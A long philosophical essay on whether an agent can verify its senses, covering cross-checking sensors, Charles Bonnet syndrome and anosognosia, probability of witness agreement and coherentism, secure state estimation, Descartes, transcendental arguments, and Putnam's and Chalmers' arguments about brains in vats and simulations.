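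If the bumper meets nothing where the camera shows an obstacle, the robot knows that something is wrong but not which of the two is at fault. If a laser range finder and an echo sounder also indicate empty floor, the camera disagrees with three other sensors, and the robot can reasonably discount it. This method catches a local fault, meaning a fault in one source, by relying on the other sources in the meantime. The robot can test any source this way, but it can't test them all at once, because it would have nothing left to check them with.

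### A fault in one sense and a fault in the checking

In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the case of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate who had begun to see men, women, birds and buildings that weren't there after he had cataract surgery. Lullin knew that his own mind was producing them, according to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a review of the causes of what doctors now call Charles Bonnet syndrome. The syndrome affects people with eye diseases such as macular degeneration and glaucoma whose thinking is otherwise healthy. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome as Another Cause of Visual Hallucinations* lists among its core features that patients fully or almost fully understand that what they see is unreal, and that the hallucinations don't extend to the other senses. These two features fit together, because a patient who sees a man on the sofa, but hears nothing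 and can pass a hand through him, has evidence from hearing and touch that the man isn't there. The clinical descriptions don't establish that patients reason this way, however.

Testimony helps too. According to *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss*, patients who don't know that eye disease can cause visions may fear that they have psychosis or dementia. They can tell that something is wrong, but they suspect their minds instead of their eyes until a doctor explains. Insight can also fail. Philip and Sebastian (2025), in *Kaleidoscope in the Mind*, describe a man of 83 who saw men with guns in his kitchen. He believed that they were living in his loft and that microphones in his bedroom were transmitting his conversations. His other beliefs made the visions more credible to him instead of exposing them as false.

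Anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own deficit, is a different kind of failure. Some people paralysed on one side by a stroke insist that they can move normally. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports this in 10–18% of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke. These patients have evidence of their paralysis. When a doctor asks them to clap, for example, only one hand moves. Yet *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that patients who have just failed to make a movement often deny the paralysis or claim to have moved.

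Most current theories, according to *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, start from a comparison the brain normally makes between the movement a person intends and the feedback from the body. The brain corrects small mismatches without the person noticing, while large ones reach awareness. On this view, the comparison fails in anosognosia. If so, showing the patient the motionless arm again will do little good, because the patient has lost the process that would register the conflict. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* mentions rival explanations: psychological denial, missing sensation from the limb, and a phantom feeling that the limb is moving.

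A patient can also be aware of one deficit but not another. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* summarises a study by Jehkonen and colleagues of 57 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, a tendency to ignore one side of space, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. So a person who has noticed one fault can't conclude that they would have noticed the others.

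The robot could have the same problem. If the program that compares its camera with its bumper breaks and returns "match" every time, the robot will find no conflicts, just as it would if both sensors were working. An agent that cross-checks its senses is therefore assuming that it can still recognise a conflict.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

How strongly agreement between sources supports a claim depends on how reliable each source is. Philosophers usually work this out with witnesses to a crime. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses a version with ten suspects, including Smith, who are all equally likely to be guilty. The initial credence that Smith did it is therefore 0.10. Suppose two witnesses who have never spoken to each other both name him.

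If each witness is right 10% of the time, they do no better than someone drawing a name from a hat. Each witness names Smith with probability 0.1 whether or not he is guilty, so each report multiplies the odds of his guilt by 0.1/0.1, or 1. Credence in his guilt stays at 0.10 no matter how many witnesses name him.

Now suppose each witness is right 20% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly across the nine innocent suspects. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 0.2. If he is innocent, the probability is 0.8/9, or about 0.089. Each report naming Smith therefore multiplies the odds of his guilt by 2.25. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 1 to 4 after one report, and reach 9 to 16 after two, which is a credence of 0.36.

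| Independent reports naming Smith | Each witness right 5% of the time | Right 10% of the time | Right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Five | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Ten | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.997 |

The witnesses in the last column are wrong four times out of five, but ten of them who agree are nearly conclusive. Mistaken witnesses seldom name the same suspect, because there are many wrong suspects to choose from. The effect is much stronger with a thousand suspects, where two agreeing witnesses who are each right 20% of the time would raise the credence from 0.001 to 0.20 and then to 0.98. Similarly, a chair could be in thousands of places in a room, so if sight and touch both indicate the same place, and their errors are independent, their agreement is strong evidence even if neither sense is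 very reliable.

### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis compared memories to witnesses to explain how they support one another. He thought agreement could make a set of weak reports highly probable, but only if each report had some credibility before anyone compared it with the others. He observed that even perfect consistency in a novel gives us no reason to think its events took place.

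Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, claiming that Lewis's own example shows that no initial credibility is necessary. If the witnesses are independent, he argued, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if everyone knows they are habitual liars. BonJour was defending *coherentism*, the theory that beliefs are justified only by how well they fit together. If he was right, an agent could begin with no trust in any of its senses and acquire trust from their agreement alone.

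Michael Huemer published a proof against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general one in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which Olsson wrote, sets out the version for two witnesses. Let A be the claim that Smith did it, and let E₁ and E₂ be the two reports that he did. The proof has two assumptions:

- *Conditional independence.* Given that Smith is guilty, one witness's report makes no difference to the probability of the other's, and the same holds given that he is innocent.
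- *No individual credibility.* Either report alone leaves the probability of A where it was, so P(A | E₁) = P(A | E₂) = P(A).

It follows that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). A report that doesn't change the probability of A is equally likely whether A is true or false, so it multiplies the odds of A by 1. Because the reports are independent, we can multiply their effects, so the two together also multiply the odds by 1. The 10% column of the table shows this case, and adding more such witnesses doesn't change the result.

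BonJour's claim still sounds plausible, and Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji have explained why. We tend to imagine witnesses we know nothing about and treat them as equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Suppose each witness is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always lies, and that liars name an innocent suspect at random. Then one report raises the credence in Smith's guilt from 0.10 to 0.50, and a second raises it to 0.90. But these witnesses had plenty of credibility from the start. A witness has no credibility only if he is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, because a liar has nine names to choose from.

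Roche grants all of this but still defends coherentism. He thinks it unreasonable to demand that agreement justify belief even when the sources are much more likely to be bad than good. He proposes a fairer test, which is whether agreement can justify belief when we don't know how reliable the sources are. If not knowing means even odds, it can. But even odds are a generous starting point. An agent that thinks its senses are as likely to be always right as always wrong already gives each report in the ten-suspect case a credence of 0.50, five times the 0.10 expected by chance, and Lewis would have called that initial credibility.

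### When the witnesses have something in common

Huemer later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism. He explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article, that independence was required to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker condition can do that. The coherentist needs only that, once the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

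An invented case shows how this can happen. The witnesses all work in one office, where either everybody is honest or everybody lies, and they haven't discussed the crime. There is a 10% chance that the office is honest. One report naming Smith leaves the probability that he is guilty at 0.10. If he is guilty, the probability that two witnesses both name him is 0.1, the chance that the office is honest. If he is innocent, both must be liars who happened to pick him, which has probability 0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or about 0.011. But two reports are nine times as likely if he is guilty, so together they raise the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to 0.50.

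Even BonJour's remark about habitual liars holds here. If there is a 99% chance that the office lies, one report *lowers* the credence in Smith's guilt to 0.01. Two reports raise it to 0.08, three to 0.45 and four to 0.88. Conditional independence fails because, if Smith is guilty, the first witness could have named him only if the office was honest, in which case the second is certain to name him too.

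An agent's senses may be like these colleagues. They share an origin, in evolution or a factory, so if one is well made, the others probably are too. An agent might therefore rationally come to trust its senses because they agree, even if it would have been right to ignore any one of them alone. But the calculation still needs a starting credence above 0 that the senses are good as a group, and it needs bad senses to make their mistakes separately. If the liars had settled on a name in advance, two reports naming an innocent Smith would have probability 0.9 × 1/9, which is 0.1, the same as if he were guilty, and their agreement would leave the credence at 0.10.

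Huemer noticed that his weaker condition, combined with the assumption of no individual credibility, has the awkward implication that Smith becomes more likely to be guilty if *neither* witness names him. Huemer avoids this by redefining "no credibility" to mean that one witness's report leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness doesn't back it up. In the office case, Smith's probability of guilt rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11 when neither colleague names him, and the rise makes sense because liars never name the culprit.

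Olsson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that conditional independence has proved useful in philosophy and computer science, and that Huemer's conditions are far less established. He also finds it ironic that Lewis used a weaker notion of independence, under which agreement between individually worthless reports *can* raise the probability of what they report. Conditional independence may well be the more useful general concept, but that doesn't mean a particular agent's senses satisfy it. For an agent that doesn't know whether its senses are good, the office may be the better model.

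Others would rather give up the probabilities. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard in which one accepts or rejects claims so as to respect as many explanatory connections as possible. With one report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain it equally well, so each scores 2. With several agreeing reports, truthfulness wins, as BonJour expected. But a tie between truthful and misleading closely resembles the even odds on honesty, which already gave a substantial starting advantage when there were ten suspects. The model cannot represent that advantage. In *Reason and Explanation*, Syndicate's discussion of his book, Poston accepts that "mere coherence cannot raise the probability" of a belief unless the data have some initial probability.

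### What coherence adds to Sosa's two levels

Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge fits this result quite well. The reliable sources behind animal knowledge supply the initial credibility that Lewis required, and reflective knowledge adds coherence.

Stewart Cohen and Van Cleve object that knowledge of reliability is still too easy to get. This seems right about Roxanne and her gas gauge, because her records can't conflict with each other. What someone sees can conflict with what they touch, so a coherent view that has survived many comparisons between the two is harder to get than hers and is better evidence. Sosa could therefore reply by requiring this kind of coherence, although his distinction as it stands doesn't require it. The reply wouldn't help against a simulation that coordinates sight with touch. The victim's senses could agree in every comparison, and their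 view could be as coherent as anyone's, but they would lack the underlying animal knowledge and have no way to find that out.

### Shared errors

Sources can spoil a cross-check without conspiring if their errors are linked. If the second of the 20% witnesses has a 50% chance of just repeating what he heard the first one say, his report raises the credence only from 0.20 to about 0.22. An independent report would raise it to 0.36. A robot with two cameras of the same model, running the same software, may have the same problem with a glass door that neither camera can detect. Human eyes share a brain, and a stick in water looks bent to both of them. Touch is a better check there because it doesn't use light.

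To know that two sources are independent, an agent has to know something about how they work, such as that touch doesn't use light. It learned this by observation. Agreement alone can't establish independence, since we would expect perfect agreement both from two excellent sources and from a source and its copy.

### Outvoting corrupted sensors

Engineers who protect power grids and chemical plants face a precise version of this problem, called *secure state estimation*. An attacker takes over some of the sensors and can make them report anything. The controller has to work out the true state of the plant from all the readings, without knowing which sensors to ignore. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves exactly when this is possible in a standard model.

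The simplest case is five thermometers in a tank of water at a constant 20°C. Each thermometer is always exactly right unless an attacker has taken it over. Suppose an attacker takes over two and makes both report 35°C. The readings are 20, 20, 20, 35 and 35. If the water is at 20°C, two thermometers are wrong, and if it is at 35°C, three are. A controller that knows the attacker has taken over at most two can therefore rule out 35°C.

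If the attacker controls three of the five thermometers and makes them all report 35°C, while the other two report 20°C, the explanation with the fewest corrupted thermometers is that the water is at 35°C. The controller therefore discards the two uncorrupted thermometers. This works only if the corrupted readings agree. If they had been 35, 41 and 57, the two readings of 20 would still have been the largest group that agreed.

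The general result covers a plant whose state changes over time. The state is a list of n numbers, x, which a known rule A turns into the next state at each step. There are p sensors, and a matrix C describes how they respond:

> x(t+1) = A x(t)
>
> y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the list of readings at time t, and e(t) is what the attacker adds to them. Its entry is 0 for every honest sensor and can be any number at all for a corrupted one. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the controller can always recover the starting state from T rounds of readings, whichever q or fewer sensors the attacker controls, if and only if this holds for every z other than 0:

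> |supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q

The vector z is the difference between two possible starting states, and "supp" gives the sensors whose uncorrupted readings would differ between them. The condition therefore requires that, for any two different starting states, more than 2q sensors would each give different uncorrupted readings in at least one of the T rounds.

An example with four thermometers and q = 2 shows why the number is 2q. If two read 20°C and two read 35°C, the water may be at 20°C with the second pair corrupted, or at 35°C with the first pair corrupted. The readings are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which is true. The same problem arises whenever 2q or fewer sensors respond to a difference between two states, because an attacker can split those sensors into two groups of at most q and corrupt either group to give the controller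 the same readings.

A controller therefore can't be guaranteed to correct for corruption in half or more of its sensors. For almost all choices of A and C, it can correct for any number below half (up to two of five, for example) once it has n rounds of readings. Further rounds never raise the number. Having many sensors isn't enough if few of them respond to what matters. Suppose only two of a plant's five sensors respond to pressure, and pressure never affects what the others measure. If one of the two is corrupted, the controller can detect that they disagree but can't determine which is right.

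All of this depends on q, the number of attacked sensors, which the readings don't reveal. Fawzi and colleagues explicitly assume it as part of their model of the attacker. Readings can show that the assumed number is too low. If five thermometers give five different temperatures, at least four of them are wrong. But readings can't show that the number is high enough, because five thermometers that agree perfectly may all be untampered with or may all be under the attacker's control. An engineer can defend a limit of two by pointing to locks, separate cables and the cost of an attack, all of which somebody has inspected. A person who wonders whether all of their senses are misleading them is considering the case where q equals p, the total number of sensors, and has no independent way to inspect them.

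### A real world as the best explanation

The argument from best explanation is an attempt to infer the external world from how things appear. Its evidence is that experiences are orderly and that sight seems to fit with touch, which the existence of an external world is supposed to explain best. Because its premises describe only experiences, the argument avoids the epistemic circularity of a track-record argument for perception, but it still relies on introspection and memory to establish what those experiences have been.

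Bertrand Russell gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He imagines seeing a cat in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat is a physical animal, it walked between them. If it is only his own sensations, it was nowhere in between, and it is hard to see how it could have got hungry while he wasn't looking. Russell admitted that we can suppose, without contradiction, that life is a dream, but he thought the common-sense view was simpler and that this was a reason to accept it.

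A sceptic can offer a stronger hypothesis than the dream. In 1990, Vogel considered a computer that has a file for every object we believe in and uses the files to produce the same experiences that the objects would. He argued that this hypothesis explains our experiences less well than the real world does, even though it seems to explain all the same things. Two real chairs can't be in the same place at once because of what it is to occupy a place. Nothing about computer files stops two of them from having the same entry for location, so the computer needs an extra rule that the real world doesn't.

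BonJour needed an argument of this kind for his coherentism because, as Roche notes, he wanted reasons independent of experience for thinking that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. He distinguished a simple demon, about which we suppose only that it causes our experiences, from an elaborate one that wants to give us exactly the coherent experiences we would have in a physical world. A simple demon could have produced any jumble of experiences, so orderly ones year after year would be surprising. The elaborate demon makes the order unsurprising, but only because we have assumed that it wants this order. BonJour thought that this assumption made the elaborate demon very improbable before we look at any evidence.

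Bayes' rule separates what the evidence does here from what the starting credences do. Define a *perfect deceiver* as one that gives every possible course of experience exactly the probability it would have in the real world. Suppose that an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the real world against a perfect deceiver. After a day of orderly experience E, its odds are:

1,000 × P(E | real world) / P(E | perfect deceiver) = 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

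After eighty years the odds are still 1,000 to 1. The agent may be right to be confident, but it was just as confident before it had seen anything.

Long experience does count against careless deceivers. Suppose the 1,000 to 1 odds are against deceivers of every kind, and 99% of the credence in deceivers goes to careless ones, which have a 1% chance each day of making a visible mistake. After a thousand days without a mistake, the careless ones have become about 23,000 times less credible relative to the real world. Almost all the remaining credence in deceivers is the 1% that went to perfect ones, and the odds for the real world have risen to about 100,000 to 1. They can't rise any further, however long the agent lives. BonJour's argument about the simple demon is sound, but the limit on the odds depends on the initial credence in the elaborate demon.

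### Whether simplicity can justify the odds

Defenders of the argument say that the real-world hypothesis deserves the higher starting credence because it is simpler. Probability theory does guarantee that a claim is at least as probable as any longer claim that contains it, so "there is a chair" is at least as probable as "there is a chair and a table". But the deceiver hypothesis doesn't contain the real-world hypothesis, since it says that there is no chair, so probability theory doesn't guarantee that the real-world hypothesis is more probable.

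People also count simplicity in different ways. Vogel counts rules, which favors the real world. Someone who counts objects might prefer a single computer to billions of galaxies. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher, argued that only minds and their ideas exist, and his view is simpler than Russell's if we count the *kinds* of thing in the world. A more exact method is to measure how long a description each hypothesis needs. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a measure in 1964, in which each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's shortest description roughly halves its starting credence, so odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to a difference of about ten digits. But the length of a description depends on the language, and changing the language can easily alter the difference by more than ten digits in either direction.

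The best reply is that everyone has to rely on simplicity. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, and a scientist who draws the straight line can prefer it only because it is simpler. Anyone who refuses to count simplicity against the deceiver would have to refuse it here too, and could not predict anything. But if the scientist's preference for straight lines is misguided, later measurements will miss the line and she can correct it. No later experience would show her that she was wrong to prefer the real world over a perfect deceiver, so she could stay wrong about it forever.

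We might defend simplicity by its record, since simple theories have often turned out true. But we learned by observation that they were true, so this is another track-record argument. A perfect deceiver would also have made simple theories succeed, because they succeed in the world it imitates. An agent that began at odds of 1 to 1 would have had the same experiences and would still be at 1 to 1. If starting there was a mistake, the agent could discover this only by reasoning that doesn't depend on what it has observed.

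## Arguments that do not start from perception

An agent can't determine by observation whether a perfect deceiver is producing its experience, but perhaps it can by reasoning. Philosophers since Descartes have looked for an argument that rules out massive deception, or makes it harmless, from premises that don't depend on perception. Such an argument would do more than the argument from best explanation, which favours the real world only if one already prefers simple theories.

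### Descartes and the circle

In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes supposed that some powerful being might have given him a mind that goes wrong even about two plus three. His way out relied on what he called clear and distinct perception. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the senses. It is the kind of understanding one has of two plus three making five while thinking about it. His argument goes roughly like this:

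1. I have an idea of an all-perfect being.
2. A cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so only an all-perfect being could have caused this idea.
3. So God exists, and he is no deceiver, because deceiving is a defect.
4. I can't help believing what I perceive clearly and distinctly, so if such a belief were false, the fault would be God's for making me that way.
5. So whatever I perceive clearly and distinctly is true.
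6. My sensations come from outside my mind. God gave me a strong tendency to believe that material things cause them, and no way of finding out if they don't.
7. So material things exist.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that reality comes in degrees and that an infinite being has more of it than a finite one. Few philosophers now accept this. Step 6 is also doubtful. Descartes noticed that sensations come whether he wants them or not, but so do dreams, and his own mind produces those. To show that his mind doesn't also produce his sensations, he claimed that nothing can be in it without his being aware of it. Hallucinations are hard to reconcile with this claim, since people who have them don't notice their minds producing them.

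An all-perfect God might seem to rule out human error, so Descartes attributes our mistakes to free will. We go wrong when we assent to something we haven't clearly understood, although we could have withheld assent. In his view, God guarantees only the beliefs that we can't help holding or can't correct.

On its own, step 7 leaves open that Descartes' mind is joined to a brain in a vat, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* points out. But Descartes then argues that if he checks a belief with all his senses, his memory and his intellect, and finds no conflict, a non-deceiving God would not leave him in error. That guarantee would rule out a deceiver who coordinates sight with touch, which agreement between the senses alone can't do. Thomas Hobbes objected that someone could dream that a dream fits in with a long past. Descartes replied that an atheist may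 infer from this kind of continuity that he is awake, but can't be certain the test is good enough unless he knows that a non-deceiving God made him.

The argument therefore depends on knowing about God, and the theologian Antoine Arnauld asked how Descartes could know. Arnauld objected that we are sure God exists only because we perceive it clearly and distinctly, but we are sure that such perceptions are true only because God exists. This is the problem of the criterion again, applied to the intellect instead of the camera.

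Fordham University's *The Cartesian Circle* reprints the objection and Descartes' reply. Descartes says that we can't doubt a proof while we attend to it, and that we need God only later, when we remember the conclusion but no longer have the steps in mind. An atheist can see clearly that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but once he stops attending to the proof, he can't answer someone who suggests that his mind might be defective.

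The reply has an obvious gap, because when Descartes stops thinking about his proof of God, he merely remembers its conclusion too, and the same doubt should apply to it. Some interpreters answer that the premises of this proof were never open to doubt. They then have to explain why a deceiver could mislead Descartes about two plus three but not about a principle concerning degrees of reality. Lex Newman and Alan Nelson suggested in 1999 that Descartes expected the proof to become unnecessary. After enough meditation, God's existence would be as evident as the fact that two is even, and the thought of a deceiving God would no longer make sense. Some passages in Descartes support this reading, but it answers the doubt only for people who reach that state.

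James Van Cleve gave probably the best defence in 1979. According to a note in *Alston on Iterative Foundationalism and Cartesian Epistemology* (1992), Van Cleve holds that perceiving something clearly and distinctly immediately justifies Descartes in believing it. Descartes needn't first be justified in believing that he perceives it clearly and distinctly, or that whatever he perceives in this way is certain. He can therefore reason his way to God's existence and to the general rule, then use the rule to justify believing that particular things are certain.

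This is the same move Alston made for the track record of the senses, and it has the same limitation. Someone with a defective mind could go through the same proof and feel just as sure of every step, so Descartes can't learn from completing it whether his own mind is sound. Bernard Williams thought the real problem was the proofs of God, not the circle, because the proofs are invalid and fail to convince people even while they are attending to them.

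### What thought and language require

A *transcendental argument* starts from something the sceptic has to accept, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* is usually some fact about our mental life, such as that we have experiences or make judgements. The argument then tries to show that this fact could not hold unless something the sceptic doubts were true.

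Immanuel Kant began with his awareness of his own existence in time. I know, for example, that I felt cold before I felt warm. Kant argued that I can order my experiences in this way only by perceiving something permanent, and that this can't be any of my own mental states, so I must be perceiving actual things outside me. If this argument worked, it would prove that an external world exists and that we have some perception of it. It wouldn't prove that perception is generally reliable, and Kant allowed that any particular experience might be a dream or a delusion.

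An argument from language aims at reliability itself. Alston discusses a version that he traces to Wittgenstein by way of the philosopher Peter van Inwagen:

1. If sense perception were unreliable, we would have no common public language.
2. Without a common public language, we would have no language at all.
3. Without language, we couldn't ask whether perception is reliable.
4. We are asking whether perception is reliable.
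5. So perception is reliable.

The argument depends mainly on step 1, which is based on the idea that children learn words by seeing what adults point at and hearing what they call it. If children mostly misperceived the objects or misheard the sounds, each would learn something different and nobody would understand anybody else.

In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud objected to transcendental arguments in general. Whenever someone claims that thought or language is possible only if some statement is true, the sceptic can reply that it is enough if we *believe* the statement, or if it looks true. Kant argues that we need something permanent against which to order our experiences, but a simulated clock that ticks steadily would help as much as a real one, provided we take it for real. In the language argument, a child in a simulation could learn the word "cup" if she seems to see the same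 cup each time she seems to hear the word.

The defender now has to show that a belief we must hold is true. One could do this with verificationism, the theory that we can use a concept only if we can tell whether it applies. But then our ability to talk meaningfully about external objects would already show that we can know whether there are any, and the rest of the defender's argument would be unnecessary. The sceptic also has no reason to accept verificationism.

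Stroud did allow that transcendental arguments could achieve something more modest. Suppose that nobody can think without believing in external objects. Then anyone who denies that there are external objects must believe in them while denying it, like someone who says "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining." Nobody can sensibly assert this, but it may be true, since a person can believe that it is raining when it isn't. Stroud called beliefs that we need in order to think "invulnerable", but he didn't think that this made them true.

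Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, replies that Stroud claimed too much. To defeat every possible transcendental argument, Stroud needs a general reason to think that belief can always take the place of truth, and the fact that believing something doesn't make it true isn't enough. This seems right, since thinking, for example, requires that a thinker exist, not just the belief that one does.

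Schüz then argues that Stroud can get his general reason only from a transcendental argument of his own, about what it takes to have beliefs about an objective world. This would commit Stroud to treating some beliefs as part of our standard for what counts as objective, much as the metre bar in Paris was the standard for a length of one metre. Schüz doesn't claim that this refutes scepticism about the external world. So Stroud's objection may not defeat every transcendental argument, but it is still convincing against the argument from language, because learning a language seems to require only a good enough appearance of other speakers and shared objects.

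Alston has a different objection to step 1 of that argument. He asks how we know that creatures with unreliable senses couldn't share a language. Without relying on observation, we can't rule out that people are born with a common language and never have to learn one, just as a manufacturer could install the same vocabulary in two robots before connecting their cameras. We believe that children have to learn their language from what they see and hear because we have observed children. The premise therefore depends on perception, which it was supposed to avoid, and the argument is epistemically circular.

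### What a brain in a vat can think about

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam asked what a brain in a vat could think about. He imagined a universe in which all conscious creatures have always been brains in a vat. A computer gives them the experiences they would have in a world of trees and houses. The machinery exists by chance, and no scientist built it.

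Putnam's answer relies on a theory about how words and thoughts refer to things. In his example, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks exactly like Winston Churchill. The ant has never come across Churchill, and its line doesn't depict him. Putnam thought that words and mental images, like the ant's line, don't refer to anything by themselves. To refer to a thing, they need the right causal connection with it.

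He had illustrated the theory in 1975 with a planet where the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The people there call it "water", and their thoughts may feel exactly like ours. But their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to H₂O, because those are the liquids each group has been drinking.

Applied to the vat, the theory gives this argument:

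1. A word can refer to trees, brains or vats only if its users have had the right kind of causal contact with such things, directly or through other speakers.
2. Lifelong brains in a vat have had no such contact, so their words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to brains and vats.
3. My words "brain" and "vat" do refer to brains and vats.
4. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

The brains have some contact with the vat, since it keeps them alive, but Putnam argues that the vat has no special connection with their use of the word "vat". Some feature of the computer program causes them to use the word, so if it refers to anything, it refers to that feature. A brain that thinks "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore wrong, because it isn't one of those features, and it can't have the true thought that it is in an actual vat.

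The argument depends mainly on the causal requirement in step 1, and many philosophers accept some version of it. Critics have been more suspicious of step 3, even though it looks too obvious to question. Anthony Brueckner asked in 1986 how I can know what my words refer to before I know whether I am in a vat. A brain in a vat can also say "my word 'vat' refers to vats", and in its language this is true. It can go through the whole argument and end with the same words as someone outside a vat, "I am not a brain in a vat", which are true in its language too.

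The argument may still be sound. If the brain's sentence means something different from mine, the brain hasn't proved anything false. But I can't use the argument to find out which situation I am in. Thomas Nagel responded that if Putnam is right, a worried person should express the worry differently, by saying that they may be unable even to think the truth about what they are, which seems no better than suspecting that one is in a vat.

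The argument also can't show someone that they weren't put in the vat recently. Suppose a surgeon removes a woman's brain on Monday night and connects it to the computer. On Tuesday she seems to see an oak outside her window. She learned the word "tree" from real trees over forty years, so she still means real trees by it, and her belief that a tree is there is false. If she thinks that she is a brain in a vat, she is right. Step 2 doesn't apply to her, so she can't use the argument to reach the false conclusion that she isn't one. Nobody else can use it to show that they aren't in her position, because her memories of an ordinary life would be like theirs.

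If she stays connected for decades, her words may gradually come to refer to features of the program. It isn't clear when this would happen, but the theory gives no protection on the first day. The robot whose camera has been replaying last week's footage is in the same position, because its camera used to work.

If all its steps are right, Putnam's argument rules out one sceptical hypothesis. It doesn't show that perception is reliable, and it doesn't rule out hypotheses in which the deception begins after an agent has learned to think about the world.

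### True beliefs about a world of computation

David Chalmers uses a similar idea about reference but reaches a different conclusion. He doesn't try to show that we aren't in a simulation. In his book *Reality+* (2022), he argues that if we are in one and always have been, most of what we believe is true anyway. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, defends this against several critics. The argument can be set out as follows:

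1. If we have always lived in a perfect simulation, then computation underlies our physical world.
2. In that case, tables are ultimately made of bits, and a table made of bits is as real as one made of particles.
3. Our beliefs about tables are about the tables we have dealt with all our lives, whatever they are ultimately made of.
4. So ordinary beliefs, such as that there is a table in the kitchen, are mostly true.

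Chalmers thinks tables would still exist if we were living in a simulation. He thinks the simulation hypothesis amounts to two claims, that somebody created our world and that its physics runs on computation, and neither implies that there are no tables. He wants us to react to it as people did when physicists discovered that a solid table is mostly empty space. They kept believing in tables but changed their minds about what tables are like.

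The argument depends mainly on step 3. If our beliefs were about the world that contains the computer, nearly all of them could be false, because that world might not contain the things we have beliefs about, such as kitchens. Chalmers holds that the beliefs of people in a simulation are mainly about the world inside it. This is plausible for someone who has always lived in the simulation, but not for someone who entered it yesterday, for the same reason that Putnam's argument doesn't help someone whose brain was recently put in a vat.

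Chalmers' argument changes which world an agent's experience has to match to count as valid. According to Chalmers, a robot that has spent its whole working life connected to a simulation has beliefs about the simulated room, not a physical one. It is right about the simulated chair, so its experience is valid. The same experience, with the same inputs, seemed invalid when the robot's beliefs were taken to be about a physical room, because most of them would then be false.

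This argument has some substance, because beliefs have to be about something, and the things an agent has always dealt with are good candidates. Whether it is enough depends on what the agent wants to know. The simulated chair is the one that matters if the agent wants to know whether the chair will be there when it rolls across the room, but knowing about that chair doesn't help it find out whether somebody is about to switch off the computer.

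### Pandora's simulation

Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, grants that simulated things are real but denies that this answers the sceptic. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora, who builds a simulation to deceive the people inside it. Pandora gives it laws of nature unlike those of her own world, a made-up history and religion, and a population of AIs who spread false information on its internet. Schneider says that the simulated world is real but still an illusion, because it was designed to give its people false beliefs.

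Chalmers answers that someone can intend to deceive people and fail. If Pandora thinks she has fooled them about whether tables exist, she has made a philosophical mistake. He makes a similar point about the laws. People in the simulation who believe that dropped objects fall are right about their own world and needn't have any opinion about Pandora's.

This is a good reply about the laws, since a law that holds inside the simulation is a real law of that world, but it doesn't work for history. If Pandora started the simulation a hundred years ago and filled it with forged ruins and documents, then the people in it who believe that Rome had emperors are wrong. They are wrong even if we interpret all their beliefs as being about the simulated world, because the past she invented never happened in any world.

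A similar problem arises for knowledge of other minds. Chalmers discusses an objection by Grace Helton, who argues that the simulation hypothesis leads to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. If some of the people we meet are programs without consciousness, our beliefs about what they feel are false. Chalmers doubts that convincing human behaviour is possible without consciousness. He adds that even if it is, this threatens our knowledge of other minds more than our knowledge of the physical world.

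On Chalmers' account of what beliefs are about, the verdict therefore varies with the belief and with the kind of simulation:

| Belief | Lifelong simulation, with its whole history simulated | Lifelong simulation, with a forged past and mindless people | Connected last night |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a chair by the door | True | True | False |
| Dropped objects fall | True | True | True of the world where one learned it |
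| Rome had emperors | True | False | True |
| The person talking to me has feelings | True, if simulated people are conscious | False | False, if only a program is talking |

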